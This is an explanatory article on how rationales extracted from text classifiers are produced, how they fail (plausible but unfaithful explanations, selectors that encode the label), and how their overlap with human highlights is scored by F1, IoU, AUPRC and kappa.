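# Rationales extracted from text classifiers: how they fail and how they are judged against human annotations

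## What a rationale is and what it is judged by

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to a category, called its label. It might label film reviews as positive or negative, or website comments as containing a personal attack or not. A rationale is a few words of the text given as the reason for its label. Some classifiers output a rationale along with the label, while other programs pick one out after a classifier has finished. People want rationales to find out why a classifier makes mistakes, check it for bias, or help a moderator decide whether to remove a comment. Researchers usually judge a rationale by comparing it with the words that a person highlighted as reasons for the same label.

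*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) uses a one-sentence negative review as an example: "this film is extraordinarily horrendous and I'm not going to waste any more words ...". An annotator (a person who labels or marks up texts for researchers) highlights "extraordinarily horrendous" and "waste any more words on it", eight of the sixteen words. Suppose a classifier also labels the review negative, and its rationale consists of "film", "horrendous" and "waste". The rationale includes two of the words the annotator highlighted, misses the other six, and adds "film", which the annotator did not highlight.

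The words the person marked are a human rationale, or human highlight. Usage varies, and Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight" for machine output too, following an argument that "rationale" credits a program with human-like intent. Under either name, the words come from the text itself. Researchers separately study explanations that people write in new sentences. Researchers count and compare rationales in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words into which a program splits a text. The polarity of a text or phrase is whether it is positive or negative.

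### Highlights as hints for training

The practice goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko's *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007). They wanted to train a classifier with less labelled data, not to explain its decisions. A program given only a long review and a single label needs many such examples to learn which of several hundred words were responsible for the label. A person who has just read the review already knows roughly which phrases determined the label, so marking them takes little effort and gives the program a hint.

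One of the three authors highlighted an average of between eight and nine phrases in each of 1,800 film reviews already known to be positive or negative. The team made copies of every review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which here gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present. During training, they required the score of a positive review to drop by at least a margin *μ* when a highlighted phrase was deleted: *w·x − w·v ≥ μ*, where *w* is the weights, *x* the original review and *v* the copy. The sign flips for negative reviews, and violations are allowed but penalised. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. For three of the four annotators the team timed, labelling and highlighting together took roughly twice as long as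 labelling alone.

The guidelines told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything and allowed them to skim passages such as plot summaries. This did little harm to training, where an unmarked phrase meant only one fewer hint. Accuracy still reached 91.7% with highlights on only half of the 1,600 reviews, and the authors suspected that it might be better to hire a lazy annotator, who marks just the most noticeable phrases. But when the highlights are used to judge a model's rationales, the model loses credit for finding relevant phrases that the annotators left unmarked.

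### Highlights as an answer key

The benchmark *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a shared test on which researchers can compare their methods, did most to bring about this change of use. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues observed that people were testing explanation methods on different datasets with different measures, which made progress hard to track. They converted seven existing datasets with human rationales to one format and published them with scoring rules and baseline models. The collection includes the film reviews and three datasets about checking claims against Wikipedia, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and drawing conclusions from reports of clinical trials. The other three datasets consist of questions to answer.

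Some of these highlights were not originally collected as explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the sentence markings in MultiRC, one of the question sets, were first used to confirm that each question required more than one sentence to answer. Other highlights were collected as explanations but were incomplete, so DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark some of the test material exhaustively. In a sample of 50 film reviews, these annotators marked 19.1% of the text, compared with 7% to 9% in the original highlighting.

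The team was fairly modest about what the collection could settle. They scored agreement with people separately from influence on the model, called their leaderboard a "results board", and chose not to favour any one measure. Later users have not always been this cautious, but the basic procedure is still in use. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four language models to pick out the words behind their own answers, and used human rationales as the ground truth for judging how plausible those words were. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, say that plausibility is still generally measured by comparison with a human explanation, but object that a single reference hides legitimate differences between people.

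### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Overlap with human highlights is an indirect measure of plausibility, not of faithfulness. A reader might well accept "horrendous" alone as the reason for a negative label, although the annotator in the example marked eight words.

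A rationale for the same review can have one of the two properties without the other, or neither. Suppose the classifier trained on data in which negative reviews mostly used the word "film" and positive ones mostly used "movie". It might then label this review negative only because it contains "film". The rationale "film" would be faithful but implausible, and "going to" would be neither faithful nor plausible. "Extraordinarily horrendous" would be plausible, because people would mark those words, but unfaithful, because the classifier did not rely on them. A reader would accept that rationale and trust the classifier to handle a review that calls a "movie" horrendous, which it may well label positive.

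If a better classifier that does rely on "extraordinarily horrendous" replaces this one, the same rationale becomes faithful as well as plausible. Its overlap with the human highlight stays the same, because the comparison involves only the two sets of words, not the classifier. High overlap therefore cannot establish faithfulness. The annotator explained why the *review* is negative, usually without having seen any classifier, so the same highlight applies to every classifier tested.

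Jacovi and Goldberg describe how easily an explanation can convince people without being true of the model. A separate program trained on human explanations and used to supply reasons for another model's decisions will tend to produce what people like to read, whether or not it is true of that model. Human judges cannot solve this by examining the explanations more closely, since a person who could tell whether an explanation reflects the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

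They object to using human annotations as an answer key, particularly when the model is wrong. An explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a faithful rationale for a wrong prediction should often look wrong. Scoring a method against highlights collected for the correct label favors rationales that contain the words the model should have used, even if it used others.

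Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Such explanations are dangerous when someone needs the actual reason for a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

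These arguments rest on constructed cases, but results in ERASER support them. DeYoung and colleagues took one classifier per dataset and ranked its input words by several methods, including the network's own attention weights, which govern how much each token contributes to a combined representation of the text, and LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. On the film reviews, the attention ranking agreed with human highlights much better than LIME's, which was hardly closer to them than a random ranking. But deleting the top-ranked words lowered the classifier's confidence more with LIME's words than with attention's, by an average of 0.19 against 0.13 on a scale where certainty is 1, so the ranking that agreed better with people was less faithful by this measure. On FEVER and e-SNLI, two other datasets in the collection, LIME scored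 better on both measures, which shows that plausibility and faithfulness can rise together and that each has to be measured separately.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the rationale and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would ever be strictly faithful and called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

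Plausibility seems worth pursuing for some uses, although *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) comes close to rejecting it as a goal. The paper treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever supplies the explanation, not as a property of the explanation, and regards pursuing it as an ethical issue. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) studied comments that contain personal attacks and pointed out that a rationale can be enough for the classifier and still mislead a person. If a site removes a comment and shows its author only one of three insults, the author may conclude that the other two were acceptable. For this use, the rationale should match a person's view of what is objectionable. Agreement with human highlights is a reasonable test of that match, but not of what the classifier relied on.

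### Six datasets

Most of the evidence about human highlights comes from a few datasets. The figures below for the first five are from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), and those for the sixth are from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020).

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Share marked | Did annotators have to mark all the evidence? |
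|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Is a film review positive or negative? | 774 | 11.3% | No |
| SST | Is a snippet from a film review positive or negative? | 19 | 34.6% | Not applicable: computed from ratings of phrases |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 21 | 25.2% | Yes |
| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia passage support or refute a claim? | 321 | 24.0% | No, though accounts differ |
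| WikiAttack | Does a comment by a Wikipedia editor contain a personal attack? | 52 | 19.1% | Yes |
| HateXplain | Is a social media post hateful, offensive or normal? | 23 | about 23% | No |

The shares are less comparable than they look, because the rationales for SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, were derived from ratings rather than highlighted by people. Crowd workers rated the sentiment of each phrase in a sentence, from single words to the whole sentence. Carton and colleagues then worked down from the whole sentence and kept every phrase whose rating was stronger than that of any phrase inside it. They kept "top notch", for example, from a much longer sentence. This method includes all the strongly worded phrases by construction, which partly explains the high share. Other researchers have since asked people to highlight SST sentences directly. One such set, which Brandl and Eberle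 use, has 263 sentences with about eight annotators each.

In WikiAttack and e-SNLI, the share of words marked differs greatly between labels, which the average does not show. A WikiAttack comment without a personal attack has nothing to highlight, so its rationale is mostly or entirely empty. In comments that do contain an attack, annotators marked about 35% of the words. Only 1,049 of the roughly 116,000 comments in WikiAttack have human rationales. In e-SNLI, the annotation rules depended on the label. If the second sentence follows from the first, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first; if the two contradict each other, at least one word in each; and if neither holds, they could mark words only in the second. As a result, the share marked ranges from about 16% for the last of these labels to nearly 40% for the first.

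The sources disagree about whether the rationales in one dataset, FEVER, are complete. DeYoung and colleagues list them as more or less complete by default. In their 2020 comparison, Carton and colleagues do not expect them to be complete, because each is a single continuous stretch of the passage and may miss other relevant text. FEVER's highlights are also whole sentences, whereas in the other five datasets people could mark single words or phrases (or, with SST, rate them).

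HateXplain is the only one of the six outside those two collections. It has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, each labelled by three annotators. If the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted the parts of the post that could justify it. Normal posts have no highlights. The highlighters were not always the people who had assigned the labels, because Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original annotators back. On average they marked about 5.5 tokens per post. The 23% in the table is approximate because it divides that number by the average length of all posts, including normal ones. The dataset is still in regular use. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) selects it, along with a Portuguese counterpart, because few benchmarks offer word-by-word highlights for tasks on which people's judgements differ.

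## How classifiers produce rationales

Few texts come with human rationales, so many classifiers must learn which words to mark from the labels alone. The words they mark depend on their training objective, and each of the three main designs can produce rationales that explain nothing.

### Selecting words before predicting

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the select-then-predict model, which consists of two neural networks. The selector processes the whole text and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. The predictor then produces the label from the selected words alone, so many researchers have regarded these rationales as faithful by design.

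Both networks train together to minimise one cost. For a text whose correct rating is *y*, the cost is

*(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|*

where *ŷ* is the rating the predictor gives and *zₜ* is 1 if the selector picks word number *t* and 0 otherwise. The squared difference penalises wrong predictions. The number *λ₁* is the price of each selected word, and *λ₂* is the price of each switch between selected and unselected words, which makes phrases cheaper than scattered words.

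In a sixteen-word review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous", selecting those two words adds a penalty of 2*λ₁* + 2*λ₂*, since the selection switches on once and off once. The penalty is 3*λ₁* + 6*λ₂* for selecting "film", "horrendous" and "waste", and 8*λ₁* + 3*λ₂* for the annotator's eight words. If the predictor can get the rating right from "extraordinarily horrendous", adding "waste any more words on it" only raises the penalty, although a person would select those words too.

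Even this short review has 65,536 possible selections, too many to try during training. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few selections from the selector's probabilities, computed the loss for each, and adjusted the selector to make those with lower loss more likely. This works, but the estimates are noisy and training can be unstable.

"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" (Lei et al., 2016) tested a model in which a selector picks words from a review and a predictor rates the review from those words alone. The data were about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. For appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences that annotators had tagged as being about appearance. A baseline that ranked words by attention reached 80.6%. The test is lenient because any word in a sentence about appearance counts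 as correct, even "the". The result shows that the selector found the right topic, but not that it found the words that made the rating high or low.

### When the selection encodes the label

The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label by itself and signal it to the predictor through the words or punctuation it marks. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a selector that marks a full stop in positive texts and a comma in negative ones. The predictor only has to learn which punctuation mark goes with which label, so its predictions are correct but the rationale is meaningless. The researchers call this degeneration and point out that position would work as well as punctuation, since the selector could mark the first word of every text in one class and the last word in the other.

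Lei and colleagues' training objective doesn't discourage the generator from using its selected tokens as a code for the label. It penalizes selecting one punctuation mark no more than selecting one meaningful word, and less than selecting any phrase. The predictor's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since a good code makes the predictor more accurate.

Yu and colleagues saw this happen when they gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. With about 10% of the words of each beer review selected, the predictor's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, almost the 87.6% of a classifier that reads the whole review. But precision, the share of selected words that the human annotations also covered, fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. In one negative review, which said that the beer looked "pretty gross" and compared it to swamp water, the selector picked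 ". looks", "no" and "no".

To fix this, they add a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training penalizes the selector unless this network does worse than the predictor by a set margin. If the selector marks only a full stop, all the evidence remains in the leftover text, so the third network does well and the selector is penalized. Carton, Mei and Resnick had independently built a similar third network into their model for personal attacks.

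For the selector that received a label, the third network brought precision back up to 85.7% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. With 20% of the words selected, recall (the share of the human-marked words that the model also selected) rose from 59.6% to 79.4%. The original two-network model gained less. Its precision rose from 86.1% to 86.5% and its recall from 80.0% to 85.2%. Yu and colleagues also showed people only the words left out of the rationale and asked them to guess the sentiment. They were right 63.5% of the time with the original model and 58.0% with the full three-network version. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the left-out words still contained some evidence.

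### Extracting from a finished classifier

If selector and predictor can develop a code by training together, an obvious response is to train them apart. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, did this in a method called FRESH, though their main aim was to make training easier. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, then score every token with an attribution method, a procedure that estimates how much each token influenced the classifier's prediction. Jain and colleagues used attention weights and gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a token.
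2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring tokens wherever they are or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone. It makes the final predictions, and the extracts are its rationales.

The attribution method doesn't have to be faithful to the first classifier. The second classifier receives only the words the method selects, so the extract is faithful to the second classifier in this limited sense.

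Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with Lei and colleagues' design, building both on BERT, a pretrained language model that can be adapted to particular tasks. They scored the labels by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On film reviews, FRESH scored 0.94 using 30% of each text, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read the full text and 0.87 for the older design. On SST, the older design averaged 0.74, but training runs that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. FRESH averaged 0.81, with runs ranging from 0.80 to 0.82. The older design scored slightly higher on one dataset, of news topics. It also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues had to fix the length of its selections to compare the two.

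FRESH is more stable and usually more accurate. But its rationales apply to the second classifier, so they are little help in understanding why the first one makes mistakes. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the method why it selected a particular extract or how the second classifier uses that extract.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that leaving the selection unexplained undermines the whole approach. In their hypothetical example, one classifier reads the full text and labels it positive or negative. A selector then marks the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a second classifier learns to predict the label from the number of marked words. The second classifier depends only on the rationale, but the first classifier, which nobody can inspect, has already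 made the decision.

The selector's code becomes very hard to notice if it marks the three most positive words after a positive decision and the three most negative words after a negative one. The rationales look sensible, but the first classifier still makes the decision for unknown reasons. This is similar to what happens in FRESH. An attribution method may well favour words that support the label the first classifier chose, and in a mixed review the second classifier would then see only one side. FRESH gives the networks no incentive to invent a code, but training them separately doesn't guarantee that the second classifier makes the decision.

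Zheng and colleagues also doubt that a third network solves the problem. A selector could mark all the real evidence, leaving nothing useful outside the rationale, and add one or two words as a signal to the predictor. If the predictor used only the signal, the rest of the rationale would have no effect on the prediction and would make the signal harder to notice.

Their experiments test only whether people can understand how a selector chooses words. They trained two select-then-predict models on SST sentences with five sentiment levels. One sampled a yes-or-no selection for each word, as Lei and colleagues did, and the other gave each word a weight between 0 and 1. They then replaced single words with synonyms, such as "writer" with "author". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the same rationale still supported the label.

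Zheng and colleagues found that when replacing a word left the model's prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in about 23% of cases for the sampling model and 34% for the weighting model. In the weighting model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge studied ten of a model's selections, then tried to match rationales to the original and altered versions of 20 other sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

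These results count against the claim that such models are interpretable by design, since people could not predict the step that determines the predictor's input. They don't show that the two models used a code, because the instability could mean that several selections worked equally well for the predictor. The user study is also small, and predicting the effect of a synonym is hard.

### One encoder with two outputs

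Select-then-predict models and FRESH predict the label from only the selected words, and they usually lose some accuracy because the predictor sees less of the text. *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) removes that restriction. Its model has one BERT encoder, which turns the text into numerical representations, and two small output layers, or heads. The label head predicts the label from the whole text, and the token head predicts whether each token belongs to the rationale. Unlike the other two designs, this one trains on human rationales as well as labels.

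Bhat and colleagues wanted to manage with very few annotated texts. They trained a "teacher" model on 100 labelled texts per class with human rationales, and used it to label and mark a large number of unannotated texts. A "student" model then learned from the teacher's output, with more weight on the labels and tokens about which the teacher was confident. The student became the next teacher and the cycle repeated. Three additional losses (penalties during training) describe what the rationales should be like:

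- The **sufficiency** loss is low when the student, given only the tokens the teacher marked, assigns the label that the teacher assigned to the full text.
- The **completeness** loss is low when the student is as uncertain as possible about the label after those tokens have gone.
- The **coherence** loss is Lei and colleagues' pair of penalties on selected words and switches.

The table gives results on two of the datasets. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, comparing the tokens the model marked with those the annotators marked, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The plain two-head model trains on labels and human rationales, without the additional losses or unannotated texts. The pipeline is a supervised version of select-then-predict from ERASER.

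| Model and training data | Movies, label F1 | Movies, token F1 | e-SNLI, label F1 | e-SNLI, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain two-head model, full training set | 93 | 41 | 90 | 30 |
| Pipeline, full training set | 87 | 15 | 73 | 70 |
| Plain two-head model, 100 texts per class | 82 | 18 | 61 | 5 |
| Full method, 100 texts per class | 86 | 21 | 67 | 15 |

These results date from 2021 and don't show what current models can do, but they do show that a model's labels and rationales are only loosely connected. On e-SNLI, the plain two-head model with the full training set was far better than the pipeline at labels and far worse at matching human rationales. It could evidently label the sentence pairs without its token head marking the words people marked. With 100 texts per class, the full method improved label F1 on the film reviews by four points but token F1 by only three, and token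 F1 remained low.

This design does not force the label to depend on the marked words. The label head could rely on "film" while the token head, trained on human highlights, marks "extraordinarily horrendous". That rationale would be plausible but unfaithful. The shared encoder makes some connection between the label and the marked words likely, and the sufficiency and completeness losses encourage it. But those losses apply during training, on texts with some tokens masked, whereas the label head reads the whole text when the model classifies a new one. Bhat and colleagues count this as an advantage because a bad rationale then need not spoil the label, but it is the main weakness for someone who relies on the rationale as an explanation.

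They also tested what each loss contributed, using 100 texts per class and cutting texts to 128 tokens. On the film reviews, training with the sufficiency loss but no length penalty produced 93% recall and 22% precision. The model marked nearly everything, which is unsurprising because the whole text is always sufficient for its own label. Its token F1 was 35.7, slightly higher than the full method's 33.5 (28% precision, 41% recall), even though a reader would learn almost nothing from a rationale that covers most of the review. On e-SNLI, the same setting gave only 12% recall, so the sufficiency loss doesn't always lead the model to mark nearly everything.

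A length penalty brought recall on the film reviews down, but made training unstable in some cases, and the completeness loss helped to steady it. Even so, on most of the datasets the rationales began to drift after about ten rounds, as the student learned from the teacher's errors. Label accuracy can hold up while this happens, so Bhat and colleagues chose when to stop by checking the rationales on held-out texts. (They also traced some wrong labels to sarcasm and shifts of context, which are problems in the texts rather than in the design.)

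*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) replaces the token head with the classifier's own attention. The rationale is the tokens that receive the most attention from a special token representing the whole text. It is more closely connected to the label than in Bhat and colleagues' model, because the same attention mechanism contributes to the prediction. ERASER's results for attention on the film reviews suggest that the connection is still incomplete.

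### Newer repairs to select-then-predict

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces coded rationales to the way selection changes the data, whereas researchers had earlier attributed them mainly to overly powerful networks. Suppose that full stops are equally common in positive and negative beer reviews. Early in training, the selector may happen to pick full stops more often from positive reviews. Among the *selected* words, a full stop now predicts a positive label, and the predictor learns this. Picking full stops from positive reviews then improves the selector's results, so it does this more often and the pattern strengthens. Training can thus introduce a spurious correlation (a pattern that predicts a label without being a reason for it) even when the original dataset has none.

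To test this, they removed the reward for correct predictions from the selector, so that it picked about 10% of each beer review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments was still about 95% accurate. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment and the predictor must have learned something else. But the predictor did much worse on reviews it had not trained on, so part of the 95% may come from memorising the training reviews rather than from a code of the full-stop kind.

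The remedy, called A2I, adds an attacker, a network that searches each text for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can make it mislabel a negative review by selecting a full stop. The predictor is then trained to give both labels equal probability when its input is the attacker's selection, so the full stop no longer indicates either label.

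Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that praise is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, and show that, under this assumption, the predictor learns to treat praise as positive with a confidence of at least 0.75. This holds even if the attacker picks genuine praise from mixed negative reviews, which could otherwise teach the predictor to ignore praise. Attacks on the standard model succeeded very often, but after the repair they succeeded only about half the time, which is close to chance.

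The effect on the rationales is less clear. In nine comparisons on beer reviews, A2I raised token F1 over Lei and colleagues' design by 0.9 to 9.0 points, and on hotel reviews about service it raised F1 from 33.5 to 47.1. But each text result comes from a single training run, and this design varies considerably from run to run. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, averaged five runs on four of the datasets and found that A2I added only 0.3 to 1.8 points. Its models selected about 15% of each text, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but the averages are probably the better guide to what A2I adds.

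Liu, Deng and colleagues address the selector's tendency to omit relevant evidence, as when "waste any more words on it" was left out of the rationale for the horrendous film. Once the predictor has enough evidence for the right label, further evidence barely improves its prediction, so the selector gets almost no signal to include it. The researchers took human rationales from beer reviews and replaced some of the words with random ones. Once more than about 60% of the words were genuine, each additional genuine word improved the prediction less. But the norm (size) of the network's internal representation of the rationale kept growing at an increasing rate.

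They therefore trained the selector to make this representation as large as possible, instead of rewarding it for a correct prediction. The idea is that words the predictor has learned to use produce large representations, while unfamiliar or useless words produce small ones. Averaged over five runs, token F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for beer appearance, from 65.8 to 68.7 for aroma, and by 1.8 and 4.2 points on two sets of hotel reviews. Combining the new objective with the old one raised F1 further, to 75.2 for appearance and 71.3 for aroma. Used alone, the new objective also removes the selector's direct reward for conveying the label, which should make it less likely to signal the label through a code, but higher overlap with human rationales doesn't establish that.

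Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, depart further from Lei and colleagues' design. They use a single model, which learns to classify full texts and also gives each token a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label. To train the scores, they feed two altered copies of the text back into the model. The model should still predict the correct label from the copy with low-scoring tokens faded out, but not from the copy with high-scoring tokens faded out. Each token's score also spreads to its neighbours, which produces longer phrases like those people mark.

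The classifier never trains on the altered copies. Only the scores adjust, so the classifier cannot learn a code from those copies, such as a full stop meaning "positive". The scores might still exploit odd reactions that the classifier already has, a known risk when a program searches for inputs that produce a given output. Brinner and Zarrieß expect training on many texts to reduce this risk, because the odd reactions differ from one text to the next.

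On the film reviews, their model reached a label F1 of 0.975, against 0.930 for Lei and colleagues' design and 0.955 for the three-network version. When each method marked as many tokens as the annotators had, token F1 was 0.544, against 0.508 and 0.465. Choosing tokens at random scored 0.312, and a model trained on human rationales scored 0.626. The gap was much larger for comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls when the rationale is removed; a larger fall is better. Averaged over rationales of different lengths, confidence fell by 0.851 for their model, against 0.210 and 0.354 for the older designs. Some of this advantage was built in, because their model's scores had been trained on almost exactly this test.

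Tests of this kind remain common. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026), which classifies tweets with images, reports token F1 and measures performance on the rationale alone and on everything except the rationale. Both deletion tests can miss a code. If a predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", it can label the text correctly from the full stop alone and fails when the full stop is deleted. Yu and colleagues addressed this by training a separate classifier on the leftover words. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) runs similar deletion tests on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but also asks lawyers to assess the extracts, and the lawyers disagreed with them.

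## Measuring overlap with human highlights

Researchers can score the overlap between a model's rationale and a human one in several ways. The scoring method affects which of two models appears to match people better, and a score that looks good may be no higher than the score from marking text at random.

### Counting shared tokens

Suppose a text has 20 tokens. A person marks four of them as the reason for the label, a model marks five, and two tokens are in both sets. Precision, the share of the model's tokens that the person also marked, is 2/5 or 0.40. Recall, the share of the person's tokens that the model also marked, is 2/4 or 0.50. Token F1 combines the two:

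*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

This gives 0.44. A quicker way to get it is to double the number of shared tokens and divide by the sum of the number the model marked and the number the annotator marked: 2 × 2 / (4 + 5). The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a model that marks only one obvious word gains little from its perfect precision.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that both the person and the model marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. They marked seven different tokens in total, two of them in common, so IoU is 2/7, or about 0.29. For a single text, either IoU or F1 can be calculated from the other, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

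Both scores count every token equally. If the person marks "not a good film", a model that omits "not" loses as much as one that omits "a". Incomplete human highlights lower precision, and DeYoung and colleagues warn that they make recall only a noisy measure of whether a model found all the evidence. (If several people marked the text, researchers usually merge their highlights into one answer key first.)

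### Matching phrases

ERASER also scores whole phrases with IoU F1. A phrase the model marked counts as correct if its IoU with some human phrase is above 0.5. Precision and recall are then calculated from matching phrases instead of tokens, and F1 combines them as before.

In the review of the horrendous film, the annotator marked "waste any more words on it". A model that marks "waste any more words" matches four of the six words, so its IoU is 0.67 and it gets full credit for the phrase. A model that marks only "waste" has an IoU of 0.17 and gets no credit. The threshold allows small differences at the edges of a phrase but penalizes models that pick out scattered words.

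The choice of overlap metric can reverse a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' select-then-predict model on film reviews, with and without human highlights. Trained on labels alone, it had a token F1 of 0.322 and an IoU F1 of 0.012. Adding human highlights lowered its token F1 to 0.285 but raised its IoU F1 to 0.124. The version trained on labels alone was better at finding the right words, but it almost never found a whole phrase.

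In their work on self-training, Brinner and Zarrieß computed IoU F1 without a threshold. They took the best IoU between each extracted phrase and any human-highlighted phrase, did the same in the other direction, and averaged these values, so an overlap that would fall just below a threshold still added to the score. IoU F1 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Scoring a ranking

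Attention, LIME and similar methods give every token a graded score, so extracting a rationale requires a cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) removes the need to choose one, because it covers precision and recall at successive cut-offs, starting with one that selects only the top-scoring token. The area is 1 if every token the annotator marked ranks above every token the annotator left unmarked. A random ranking scores roughly the share of tokens that the annotator marked.

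That share differs between datasets, which makes the raw scores misleading. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, attention had an AUPRC of 0.606 on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and 0.417 on the film reviews. Random rankings scored 0.594 on CoS-E and 0.259 on the film reviews, so attention beat random by more on the film reviews, despite its lower score there. On CoS-E, attention was barely better than random, and LIME, at 0.544, was worse than random.

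AUPRC also doesn't measure whether a method marks a sensible number of words. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* compares its model on HateXplain with an older recurrent network whose attention had also been trained on human highlights. The older network ranked words better, with an AUPRC of 0.841 against 0.753, but the rationales cut from its ranking matched fewer human phrases, with an IoU F1 of 0.222 against 0.539.

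The newer model's precision was 0.937 and its recall 0.579, so it marked few words, nearly all of them correctly. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.72, but the paper reports a token F1 of 0.651. The two F1 figures probably differ because the researchers computed F1 for each post and then averaged the scores. This common method gives a different result from computing F1 from average precision and average recall.

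### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two sets of marks with the agreement one would expect by chance:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of tokens on which the person and the model agree, including those that neither marked, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had placed their marks at random. In the 20-token text, they agree on two marked tokens and 13 unmarked ones, so *pₒ* is 15/20, or 0.75. The person marked 20% of the tokens and the model 25%, so *pₑ* is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.65. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.29.

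If the text has only ten tokens, with the same four human marks, five model marks and two in common, the human and model labels match on five tokens, an observed agreement of 0.50. Chance agreement is also 0.50, so kappa is 0.

| Score | 20-token text | 10-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| IoU | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0 |
| Average F1 of five random tokens | 0.22 | 0.44 |

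The last row explains the change. Five tokens picked at random from ten will include, on average, two of the four that the person marked, the same number the model selected. F1 and IoU don't reflect this because their formulas leave out tokens that neither the model nor the person marked.

Brandl and Eberle prefer kappa to F1 because F1 has a higher baseline when people mark close to half of the tokens, and because it doesn't correct for chance agreement. If a person and a model each mark 10% of a text at random, their expected F1 is 0.10, and if each marks half, it is 0.50. The same F1 therefore shows much less agreement beyond chance on SST, where rationales cover about a third of each sentence, than on the film reviews, where they cover about a tenth of the text.

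Kappa's correction for chance nearly disappears on long texts with short highlights. With the counts from the example, kappa rises to 0.42 in a text of 100 tokens and approaches the F1 of 0.44 as the text grows. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives this limit for the case where only one of the two kinds of error occurs. The small correction accurately reflects how little overlap would occur by chance, but chance is a weak baseline on a long review, where a model can beat it simply by not marking the plot summary. Kappa is also 0 whenever the person marked nothing, whether the model marks one token or twenty.

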